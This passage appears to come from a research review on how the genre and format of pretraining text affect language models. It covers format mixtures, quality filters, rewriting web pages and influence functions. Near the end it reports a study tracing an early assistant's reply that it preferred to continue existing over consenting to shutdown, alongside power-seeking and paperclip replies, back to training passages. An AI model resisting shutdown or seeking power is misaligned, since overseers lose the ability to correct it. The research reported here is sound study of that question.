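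Like how-to text, informational pages benefit from a matching benchmark, since they cover the subjects that MMLU tests. None of the nine benchmarks matches news or advertising.

### Choosing formats to suit a benchmark

Wettig and colleagues started with a benchmark and searched for the mixture of formats that suited it. They had a large language model label sample pages by topic and format, trained small classifiers to copy those labels, and used the classifiers to label 200 billion tokens of web text. They then trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture, and measured how well each predicted the benchmark's correct answers. They fitted a formula to these results to estimate the prediction error, or loss, for any mixture, and used it to find the mixture with the lowest estimated loss. They capped each format at 6.5 times its natural share so that the data wouldn't run out.

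They also measured how two quality filters change each format's share of the same web text. In the next table, 1 means that the share stays the same and 2 means that it doubles.

| Format | Natural share | Mixture for MMLU | Mixture for HellaSwag | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 6.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
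| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Documentation | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| News article | 9.0% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Product page | 11.5% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The HellaSwag mixture is one-fifth tutorials, and this taxonomy gives a WikiHow page as an example of a tutorial. A mixture designed for one test can lower the score on the other. When Wettig and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the mixtures, the format mixture for MMLU raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 32.0% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.3%.

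The tutorial-heavy mixture offers a rough check on the objection about how-to benchmarks. It raised HellaSwag by 3.1 points and PIQA by 1.7. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks was 0.7 points, and scores fell on two of them. The benefit is mostly on the how-to benchmarks, consistent with the objection, though a little may carry over to other tasks. That smaller gain might not come from the tutorials, because the mixture also contains fewer product pages and less spam. These results, too, come from single runs.

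#### What the filters keep

Wettig and colleagues kept the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens out of 200 billion, or 15%. Multiplying 15% by the figures in the last two columns gives k, the chance that a filter keeps a page of a given format (counted in tokens). The FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 63% of knowledge articles and 11% of news articles. The DCLM filter kept roughly half of question-and-answer forums and 6% or 7% of news articles.

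These numbers support Seo and colleagues' suspicion that DCLM's classifier gives news low scores, since news loses more than half its share across 200 billion tokens. Documentation, the closest of the 24 formats to a specification, does well under both filters, and better than the FineWeb-Edu rating instructions would suggest. But this category is mostly technical writing for developers and includes source code, so the result may be weak evidence about other specifications. DCLM's preference for creative writing is harder to predict from a description of its training examples.

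Much of a filter's benefit can come from the topics and formats it favors. Wettig and colleagues measured the share of each topic and format in the filtered text, then drew pages at random in those proportions, ignoring the filters' scores. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain of 2.6 points and 35% of DCLM's 3.5-point gain. FineWeb-Edu seems to help largely by selecting certain topics and formats, whereas DCLM helps more by choosing among pages of the same topic and format.

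#### Format as well as topic

Wettig and colleagues labelled topic and format separately, so they could partly separate a text's form from its subject, which Myntti and colleagues could not do with registers. Their topic mixture, tuned to MMLU and HellaSwag together, raised the nine-benchmark average from 51.6% to 53.7%. Applying the format mixture as well raised it to 54.6%, with most of the extra gain on HellaSwag and PIQA. Format therefore appears to have an effect beyond that of broad topic. The comparison doesn't isolate form completely, because texts on the same topic, such as a cooking tutorial and a restaurant announcement, still contain different facts.

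Mixtures also worked with filters. The mixture set how many tokens came from each combination of topic and format, and the filter then picked the best-scoring pages within each.

| Selection method | Average without mixture (%) | Average with topic and format mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 56.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter by itself lowered HellaSwag scores from 57.5% with no filter to 56.0%. With the mixture, they reached 62.5%. A developer who knows which formats a filter underrepresents can add them back, as long as a benchmark shows they are missing.

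Later work has used the topics more than the formats. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web text for Olmo 3 by the 24 topics alone. *Olmix* (2026) describes the method that set the topic proportions and compares its design choices on the same topics. *LinMix* (2026) uses both topics and formats, in 288 topic–format pairs that cover 94% of the corpus. One of its targets combines HellaSwag and PIQA. Both benchmarks have origins in how-to writing, so this may amount to tuning for it twice.

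### Taking one genre away

No developer would build a model by training it on a single genre, so removing one genre from a mixture is a more realistic test. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, did this for Québec French. They started from CroissantLLM, an already trained French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters, and continued next-token training on 30 million tokens of Québec text. They froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones. When they removed a genre, they replaced it with text from the others to keep the amount of training the same. Each figure below is the mean of three runs.

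| Genre removed | Size in full corpus | Regional expressions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.7% | 40.5% |
| Literature | 15.4 million tokens | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Wikipedia | 31.2 million | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| News | 5.9 million | 34.8% | 45.8% |
| Forums and social media | 31.2 million | 34.9% | 41.9% |
| Speech and video comments | 3.0 million | 33.7% | 39.7% |

The expressions test gives ten possible meanings for each of 4,633 Québec idioms. The model scored 27.5% before any of this training, so leaving out literature eliminated almost the whole gain. Removing Wikipedia, which is twice as large, didn't change the score, but Wikipedia may still have contributed something, since removing it left room for more literature. The amount of text clearly isn't all that matters, because doubling the training to 60 million tokens of mixed text gave a score of only 33.8%.

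Khan and colleagues suggest that the literature, which consists of older public-domain works, contains the traditional expressions that the test asks about. If so, this is another match between genre and benchmark, this time in vocabulary. They haven't counted how often the expressions occur in each genre, which would be fairly simple to do.

The reading comprehension scores could lead to a different choice. The model scored 56.2% on that test before the extra training. Every version of the training lowered the score, and the version without news lowered it the least. However, the test has only 178 questions, so a difference of five points is about nine questions.

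Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, would have misled a developer. Lower is better, and without literature, perplexity on held-out Québec French fell from 15.9 to 10.5, the best result for this model. But the model's score on regional expressions was the worst of any version in the table. Khan and colleagues explain that literary prose has many unusual words and is hard to predict, so leaving it out makes the prediction task easier.

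The value of a genre also depended on the model. Khan and colleagues ran the removal experiment only on CroissantLLM, which had gained the most from Québec text, but they compared formal text (literature, Wikipedia and news) with informal text on nine models. Informal text lowered the expressions score in eight. Formal text mainly helped the weaker models, and the two with the best starting scores got slightly worse. A strong model may have already learned what it can from a genre, or 30 million tokens and a small set of added parameters may be too little to change it.

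### Useful pages below the cutoff

If filters undervalue some kinds of page, some of the pages they reject should be good training text. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, looked for such pages in a web collection at Amazon. Three quality classifiers had together sorted the pages into 200 levels, and developers conventionally train mostly on level 200. The team searched levels 191–199 and also levels 150–190, which developers often throw away.

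Each page had labels for several properties, including the level of education it assumes, how much reasoning it contains, and a new one, timeliness. Timeliness runs from text that goes out of date within days, such as breaking news, to "completely evergreen" text, such as scientific laws and how-to guides. The best filter kept evergreen pages that assume more education than a general audience has and contain at least intermediate reasoning. About 10% of the text in levels 191–199 passed this filter.

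The models were compared by their loss on correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the model trained on the selected text from levels 191–199 had a loss 18% lower than a model trained on unfiltered text from those levels, and 11% lower than a model trained on level 200. On two coding tests, its loss was 14% lower than the level 200 model's. Even a model trained on the selected text from levels 150–190 did better than the level 200 model on coding. On MMLU, the filter helped slightly, but the level 200 model was still ahead.

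Varshney and colleagues filtered text by timeliness and used document type only to analyse the results, but the two are closely related. In levels 191–199, news articles make up 85% of the most time-sensitive text and 0.4% of the evergreen text. Knowledge articles, tutorials, question-and-answer forums, academic writing and documentation make up 78% of the evergreen text. Selecting evergreen text therefore also removes nearly all the news and brings in many more tutorials and forum answers.

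Timeliness may matter in itself, or it may only be a proxy for these kinds of document. An experiment could test this by fixing the share of each format with the quotas that Wettig and colleagues used, then selecting evergreen pages within each format. Varshney and colleagues report that time-sensitive text is harmful for mathematics. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and MMLU, so none of them tests knowledge of recent events.

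### Capabilities and values

A genre's worth in all these experiments depends on the test. News looks poor nearly everywhere, on tests that seldom ask about the news.

None of the tests measured values. The closest is Social IQa, one of the nine benchmarks that Myntti and colleagues used, which tests whether a model understands a social situation, not how it would act in one. Models trained on opinion and narrative text did well on it, but that is not evidence that such text makes a model kinder or more honest. The search for the best mixture could in principle use a behaviour score instead of MMLU, but its 50-million-parameter models may be too small to make meaningful choices, and later chat training could change what they had learned.

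## Rewriting the same content in another format

Rewriting text in another format isolates the effect of form better than comparing genres does. Researchers have a language model rewrite a set of web pages in another format, then compare a model trained on the rewrites with one trained on the originals. The subjects and most of the facts stay the same, so any difference between the two models is more likely to come from the form.

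Developers also have reason to rewrite text when they run short of training data. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that filters as strict as DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's leave too little text for a training run of many trillions of tokens.

### From web page to comparison

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rephrasing the Web*. They took passages from C4, a noisy collection of web pages, and limited them to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information in rewriting. They prompted Mistral 7B, a chat model, to paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia. They used another prompt to turn passages into question-and-answer conversations. They mixed rewrites and original text in equal parts, since rewrites alone are too clean to prepare a model for typos and messy pages. They then trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion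 tokens of the mixture and compared them with models trained for just as long on C4 alone.

The mixture raised the average score on eight general tests from 47.3% to 49.4%, and on five specialised tests from 43.5% to 45.5%, using half as much original text. The number of training tokens was equal, but the mixture took more compute overall because the rewrites had to be generated first. Generating 85 billion tokens of them took about 25,000 GPU-hours, more than training one of the models.

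### One paragraph in three forms

Here is an invented blog post with two possible rewrites.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Blog post | Got to the hut at 3,000 metres around six, starving. The beans took forever! Anna says water up there only gets to about 90 °C. Next time we're bringing a pressure cooker. |
| Encyclopedia entry | At an altitude of 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C. Beans therefore take longer to cook than at sea level, and a pressure cooker can shorten the cooking time. |
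| Questions and answers | At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres? About 90 °C. Why do beans take so long to cook there? Because the water never gets hotter than about 90 °C. What would help? A pressure cooker. |

For two of these versions, the loss on "90" is

blog post: −log p("90" | "… Anna says water up there only gets to about")

questions and answers: −log p("90" | "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres? About")

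In the blog post, the model has to connect "up there" with a hut mentioned two sentences earlier. In the question-and-answer version, the altitude is in the question, and a user might later ask that question in nearly the same words. This version also repeats the number to explain why the beans cook slowly. In ordinary pretraining, the model also learns to write the questions. The encyclopedia entry also puts the altitude close to the number, but in a statement rather than a question.

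Both rewrites change some of the content. They leave out Anna and the hungry hikers. The encyclopedia entry also adds a comparison with sea level and states that a pressure cooker shortens cooking, which the blog post only implies.

### Formats that contain questions

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of formats in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the study behind Hugging Face's FinePhrase dataset. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half from web pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5 and half from rewrites of such pages by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Each score below averages 12 benchmarks. Several of the individual benchmark scores are far below what guessing would get, so they can't be plain percentages of correct answers.

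| Form of the rewritten half | Average score | Gain over original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with solution | 15.31 | 3.49 |
| Table, plus one question and answer | 14.83 | 3.01 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 | 2.76 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 | 2.63 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 | 2.48 |
| Continuation of the page | 13.73 | 1.91 |
| Improved draft, after planning | 13.72 | 1.90 |
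| Condensed version | 13.17 | 1.35 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 | 1.32 |
| List of key facts | 13.11 | 1.29 |
| Summary | 13.01 | 1.19 |
| Textbook-style passage | 11.81 | −0.01 |
| No rewriting | 11.82 | – |

Niklaus and colleagues repeated the comparison between tables and original pages with different random seeds, and scores typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The ranking of the FAQ and tutorial formats could therefore be due to chance, but the 1.4-point gap between the question-and-answer format and Wikipedia style probably isn't. Wikipedia style can raise a page's filter score, but it is one of the weaker formats in these results.

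Four of the five best formats contain questions with answers. The prompt for tables also called for a question about the table, so the format's high score can't be attributed to the table alone. Some of the "maths problems" are ordinary questions. In one published sample, a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams became a question about who he was, with a short biography as the "solution".

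About 1.0 point of the question-and-answer format's 1.4-point lead over Wikipedia style comes from SQuAD and DROP, two reading-comprehension tests in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. This is a rough calculation from the separate scores.

In the single-genre experiments, how-to pages did well on HellaSwag and PIQA. If step-by-step writing caused that, rewriting other pages as tutorials should also raise those scores. It raised them only slightly, from 7.5 to 7.7 on HellaSwag and from 5.7 to 6.1 on PIQA, and rewriting pages as maths problems produced almost the same gains. This suggests that real how-to pages help because of their subject matter. The evidence is weak, though, because a small rewriter often produces poor tutorials, such as a "step-by-step tutorial" on Williams that is actually a summary of his career.

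Maini and colleagues also found that a model trained on question-and-answer rewrites scored higher than one trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites, by 48.4% to 46.7% on the general tests and 45.0% to 40.8% on the specialised ones. The larger gap is misleading, because PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, accounts for 16 of the 21 points that separate the two models across the five specialised tests. On the other four, the gap averages a little over one point. The low PubMedQA score looks like an accident, since the model trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites and original text scored 46.2%, while a model trained on the same kind of rewrites alone scored 59.4%.

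### Predicting ordinary text

Questions and answers are no longer clearly the best format when researchers measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral 7B to rewrite unfiltered web pages as polished prose or as questions and answers, and measured the models' loss on a varied collection of English text.

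Kang and colleagues found that training on rewrites alone was no better than training on web pages. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss as web pages alone 5 to 10 times faster. They also estimated the lowest loss each kind of training text could reach with unlimited data and model size. The lowest estimate was for a mixture with one-third polished prose. The highest was for web pages alone, followed by questions and answers alone.

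Training only on synthetic textbooks gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks reached a lower loss than web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not. However, the textbooks were new documents that Mistral generated from short prompts, so they differed from the web pages in content as well as form.

The best share of rewrites in the training data also depends on the measure. Kang and colleagues found that it settled at about 30% and was always below half. Niklaus and colleagues, who measured benchmark scores, got their best results at 60–80%.

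### Rewriting as a product

In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters, some of the largest in this literature, on 180 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 40% were synthetic and 60% came from RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web dataset. The models averaged 63.7% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for RedPajama alone and 61.1% for a mixture with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text. DatologyAI sells data curation and BeyondWeb is part of its product, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

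BeyondWeb's 7.1-point gain over RedPajama combines the effects of rewriting and selection, because DatologyAI rewrote pages from a high-quality part of DCLM's dataset. BeyondWeb also mixes several formats, including questions and answers and teaching-style text, so its overall score can't show which formats helped.

### Pages as answers to real requests

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) trained models only on instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks. For each web page, software looked for templates that could be answered from the page, and a small model filled in the blanks and built an answer. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the page. A judge model then removed poor pairs.

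The FineInstructions paper uses MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks, to compare 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on equal numbers of tokens. In the 300-billion-token experiment, the model trained on FineInstructions scored 33.0%, compared with 27.1% for Nemotron-CC's questions and answers, 24.0% for the original pages and 22.8% for rewrites following Maini and colleagues. With a different set of pages and 23 billion tokens, the scores were 31.7% for FineInstructions and 17.8% for the original pages.

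On AlpacaEval, where a language model chooses the better of two replies to a user's request, the judge preferred the FineInstructions model's replies to those of the original-page model 64% of the time and to those of the question-and-answer model 76% of the time. Evidently, a question-and-answer layout is not enough to teach a model to answer requests well. Many of Nemotron-CC's questions make sense only beside their source page (one asks which club "Helen" likes), so they are poor practice for answering users' requests.

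These tests suit a model trained to follow instructions, and Patel and colleagues accept that ordinary pretraining would probably do better at predicting text. They argue that format alone can't explain why their method beats other rewriting methods, since those also turn pages into questions and answers. This is fair, but the argument doesn't apply to their method's lead over training on the original pages. A developer would normally give a model pretrained on ordinary pages some chat training before using it to give advice. The main comparison leaves out chat training, which might close much of the gap.

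### Why rewriting helps

The hut example illustrates four possible reasons for the gains. The question-and-answer version looks like a test item. Both rewrites use fewer words on the hikers, so the information is denser. A model trained on both the blog post and a rewrite is exposed to the same fact in different wording. The rewriting model also adds information that isn't in the blog post, such as the comparison with sea level.

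**Resemblance to the test** probably explains much of the lead that questions and answers have over encyclopedic prose, since so much of that lead comes from reading comprehension. It can't be the only reason rewriting helps, because Kang and colleagues saw faster learning without using any benchmark questions. They also checked whether the rewrites had word frequencies closer to those of their test text, and found that unmixed web pages were the closest match. The check did not cover sentence structure or layout. DatologyAI added more natural conversation to the training data and found modest gains that soon levelled off.

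Leaked test questions don't explain the advantage of rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues counted documents that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with a benchmark, and found fewer in the rewrites (735 per billion tokens) than in the source pages (841 per billion).

The evidence that **denser information** helps is weaker. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of web pages nearly matched Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a larger model, and took this as a sign that density matters. But in the FinePhrase comparison, summaries, condensed versions and lists of facts gained 1.2 to 1.4 points, about the same as a Wikipedia-style paraphrase with no instruction to shorten. Shortening the text seems to have added nothing beyond the benefit of tidier prose. A more direct test would give every format the same number of facts per thousand tokens.

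**Varied wording** could explain why rewrites work best alongside original text. For tutorials, adding original pages raised the score from 12.3 to 14.3. But the gain could also come from slang, typos and other features that original pages have and rewrites lack. Maini and colleagues tested cruder variation by replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random. The resulting models predicted text much less well than one trained with rewrites, so surface changes like these are not enough to match rewriting.

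Adding more styles doesn't always help. When Maini and colleagues combined Wikipedia-style and question-and-answer rewrites, their models averaged at most 48.0% on general tests, compared with 48.4% with question-and-answer rewrites alone. DatologyAI reports that variety matters more in long training runs, where text in a single style stops helping.

Niklaus and colleagues attribute differences between rewriting models to variety as well. Training on rewrites by SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face, gave an average score of 16.6, compared with 14.5 for rewrites by Qwen 3. About three quarters of Qwen's maths problems began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2's were much more varied, though only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% of Qwen's. But Falcon 3's text gave a better model than Gemma 3's, even though Falcon produced 476 different openings and Gemma produced 1,857.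 SmolLM2's own training also included rewriting, which may be the simpler explanation for its higher score.

**Added knowledge** is the hardest explanation to rule out. If it were the main cause, rewriters that know more should produce better training text, but mostly they don't. Training on text rewritten by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a score of 14.8 on maths problems, compared with 15.3 for the 1-billion-parameter version. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama rewriter produced better results than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one brought no further gain. The copying rule in FineInstructions also limits how much the rewriter can add.

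Yet even the smallest useful rewriter was trained on far more text than the models trained on its output. Maini and colleagues checked that rewrites stayed close to their originals in meaning, but a rewrite could pass that check and still correct a false claim. They suspect that this happened on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where training on rewrites alone gave a score of 44.0%, compared with about 34% for C4. In a smaller comparison, question-and-answer rewrites led to a score of 43.0% and Wikipedia-style ones to 36.3%. If the rewriter was correcting mistakes, it apparently did so mainly when writing questions and answers.

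The other three explanations also don't easily account for the continuation prompt's result. The prompt produced new text in the style of the original page, with no instruction to summarise, restate or ask questions, and it still gained 1.9 points. The new material had to come from the rewriting model. DatologyAI found little benefit from continuations compared with repeating web pages, so the result may depend on the source text. Experiments that use documents or chats to teach a model invented facts avoid the problem of knowledge added by the rewriting model, because it can't have learned those facts beforehand.

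### Preparing for later training

Text in a new format might also make a later stage of training easier. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* tests this idea with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 128 billion tokens, mostly C4, and added one kind of specialised text partway through. They then fine-tuned the models on Python code, school maths, science questions or LIMA, a small set of general instructions and answers.

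They measured how much closer the added text M was than C4 to the fine-tuning data T:

proximity advantage = prox(M, T) − prox(C4, T)

Here, prox compares how often each token occurs in two collections. Text with a larger advantage generally gave better results after fine-tuning; the correlation was 0.87 for the smallest models. Adding code cut the largest model's loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, and adding maths cut its loss on school maths from 0.94 to 0.85.

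The proposed mechanism is a better starting point. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting its pretraining text, and the researchers derive a limit on how much worse:

rise in pretraining loss ≤ −η Σ (gₚ · gₜ) + Lη (J₀ − J*)

η is the step size, and gₚ and gₜ are the gradients for the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. Their product is positive when a step that helps with one also helps with the other. L measures how sharply the pretraining loss can curve, J₀ is the fine-tuning loss at the start, and J* is its lowest possible value. Suitable midtraining lowers J₀, so fine-tuning has less to change. After fine-tuning on school maths, the model that had seen extra maths also predicted C4 better, with a loss of 3.02 instead of 3.13.

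The experiment offers little evidence that chat-like documents prepare a model for chat training. Adding FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions and responses, left the loss on LIMA at 3.316. FLAN made up only 5% of the mixture, but a collection of general knowledge and dialogue that made up 20% lowered the loss by only 0.002. The successful maths text consisted of worked problems, so it matched the later training in both subject and form. Because the proximity measure counts tokens without regard to their order, it would barely change if a text were laid out differently with the same words.

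## What influence estimates say about genre

The comparisons so far required a new model for each kind of text. With influence estimates, a researcher can use a single trained model and calculate how much each training document contributed to one of its answers. If encyclopedia entries shape models more than forum posts do, they should appear unusually often among the highest-scoring documents.

### From one document to one answer

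The encyclopedia entry about boiling water may affect a model's answer to the question "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" The question and answer together form the query. The direct way to measure the entry's effect is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the two models, but this requires a full training run for each document. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result from the existing model.

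The first step is to give the document slightly more weight. Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over N documents. With an extra weight ε on document d, the best parameters become

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(d, θ)

Here L is the loss and the z's are the training documents. Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1/N gives a model trained on one more copy of d.

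The second step is to find how the parameters move. At the lowest point of the loss the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(d, θ(ε)) = 0

When ε rises a little above 0, the parameters have to shift to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε gives the shift:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, keeps the shift small in directions where the loss on all the other documents would rise steeply.

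The last step is to see what the shift does to the loss on the query, q. That change is ∇L(q)ᵀ times dθ/dε. With the sign reversed, so that a positive score means the document made the answer more likely, the result is

influence of d on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Suppose a toy model has one parameter, the curvature is 4, the document's gradient is −2 and the query's gradient is −3. The influence is (−3) × (−2) ÷ 4 = 1.5. With 1,000 training documents, one more copy would lower the loss on the query by about 0.0015. Likewise, in a language model with billions of parameters, a document scores high if learning to predict it also helps the model predict the answer.

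The derivation only holds if training has reached a single best set of parameters. Developers usually stop training earlier, and many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces H with an approximation that works in these cases. The resulting scores estimate what would happen if the finished model learned a little more from the document while staying close to its current outputs and parameters. A story that appeared early in training and changed how the model learned from everything afterwards could get a low score.

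### Three ways to do the calculation

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with the product of two much smaller tables, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by re-estimating the curvature along the main directions.

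*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) introduced TrackStar, a method that needs less computation. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, reduces the weight of components that are large for most documents, and scales every gradient to the same length. A document's score is the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the query's, which ranges from −1 to 1. Because each compressed gradient can be stored and reused, the researchers could search the entire training set of an 8-billion-parameter model. That set had 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens.

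A third method, MAGIC, records every step of a training run and works backwards through the steps to calculate how a change in one document's weight would have changed the final loss. It doesn't use the Hessian. This comes closer to answering the original question about retraining, but it is hard to scale, and the study below that uses it applied it to a short fine-tuning run.

### Counting genres among the top documents

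To test for a genre effect, a researcher can compare a genre's share of the most influential documents with its share of all the documents searched:

multiplier = share of the k most influential documents ÷ share of the whole sample

In this invented example, a researcher ranks 100,000 documents by their influence on a query and looks at both ends of the ranking. Random selection would give a multiplier of 1.

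| Genre (invented numbers) | Share of sample | Expected in any 500 | Among the 500 most helpful | Among the 500 most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to guides | 4% | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 2% | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| News | 10% | 50 | 25 | 50 |

How-to guides and encyclopedia entries both have a multiplier of 3 at the top. But how-to guides are almost as over-represented at the bottom, so they have strong effects in both directions, while encyclopedia entries mostly help. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that "most influential" can mean the largest scores regardless of sign or only the most positive ones. If sign is ignored, how-to guides would clearly outrank encyclopedia entries.

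The multiplier describes a typical document, so a common genre with a low multiplier can still have more total influence than a rare genre with a high one. In the four-route product from the start of this reference, the multiplier is evidence about e, the effect of one exposure, measured near the end of training.

### Role-played answers about shutdown

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. A user said that an experiment was over and asked if the assistant consented to being shut down, and the assistant replied that it would prefer to continue existing. The researchers searched part of the pretraining data for the passages that most increased the likelihood of this reply.

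For the largest model, the most influential training passages for one reply were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person and often wants to survive. In the top passage, a spaceship's computer named Hal tells the departing crew that it has enjoyed working with them. The second passage was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For two other replies, one about gaining power and resources and one about making as many paperclips as possible, the top passages were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

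Fiction ranked highest for one reply and non-fiction for the other two. The passages match the theme of each reply, so subject matter explains the results at least as well as genre does. Grosse and colleagues didn't report how common science fiction was in the text they searched, so we can't calculate a multiplier for the genre's influence. They also calculated influence on the pretrained models, although the assistant that gave the replies had been trained further.

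In the smallest model, much of the apparent influence came from shared words. The top passages for the shutdown reply included one on bishops in the American colonies and one on Israeli coalition politics, which contained words such as "continue" and "existing". One of the top passages for the paperclip reply was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Counting the genres of such a model's top passages could mostly measure shared vocabulary. Influence seems to depend less on shared words in larger models. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), when the researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, the top English passages still influenced it, and the influence was stronger in larger models.

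#### Changing the order of the words

Grosse and colleagues also tested form more directly. They wrote artificial training sentences and calculated the influence each would have, without training on them. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", scored only on the name. Sentences with quite different wording had consistently high influence as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence. Removing the rest of such a sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

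The same thing happened with translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, a training passage with each English sentence before its translation scored 0.116. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, not much more than the Mandarin text alone (0.020).

Different formats tend to put information in different orders. A question-and-answer page puts the question before the answer, as in a conversation with a user. An encyclopedia biography usually opens with the person's name, so it should help a model more with "Who was Zorald Pfaff?" than with "Who was the first president of Astrobia?" This prediction is based on the word-order results, as the researchers didn't compare genres. They also warn that full training may let a model generalise across word orders in ways that influence functions miss.

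### Sources that rank high and low

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counted influential documents by source. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. For each model, they ranked the documents by influence on 40 factual queries and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning queries involved arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

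The next table gives the multipliers they report for the most over-represented sources, with k set to 50. A dash marks a value they show only in a chart.

| Source | Factual, 7B | Factual, 35B | Reasoning, 7B | Reasoning, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and trivia | 27 | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| StackExchange | – | – | 50 | 62 |

The body of the paper gives a lower figure for StackExchange, about ten times its expected share across the top portions of the rankings.

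The bottom of the ranking had almost the same pattern of sources as the top, so this pattern may not mean that encyclopedia text helps with facts and forum answers help with reasoning. Code and StackExchange were also over-represented for control queries that required no reasoning, such as one that gave the slope of a line and then asked for it. These sources seem to have strong effects on this kind of text in general, whether helpful or harmful.

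A text's source is also a poor proxy for its genre. StackExchange combines a question-and-answer format with technical subjects and a lot of code, so its high multiplier could come from any of these. The label "Maths and trivia" covers two subjects.

The individual documents are more informative. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document for the 7B model was a list of trivia questions in the same form as the query, including nearly the same question and its answer. For a question about the name of a housefly's larva, a pest-control company's web page ranked sixth for the 35B model, although commercial text did poorly in the single-genre training runs.

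The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual queries with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model, but for only 7.4% and 0% of the reasoning queries. Documents that demonstrated a similar procedure ranked high for the reasoning queries instead. One set of worked exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries with the 7B model and all 20 with the 35B model.

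Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge, and it can appear outside the how-to genre. A JavaScript function, a multiple-choice question with a solution and a forum answer can all demonstrate the same calculation. If they are right, a document's genre may matter less than whether it works through the steps.

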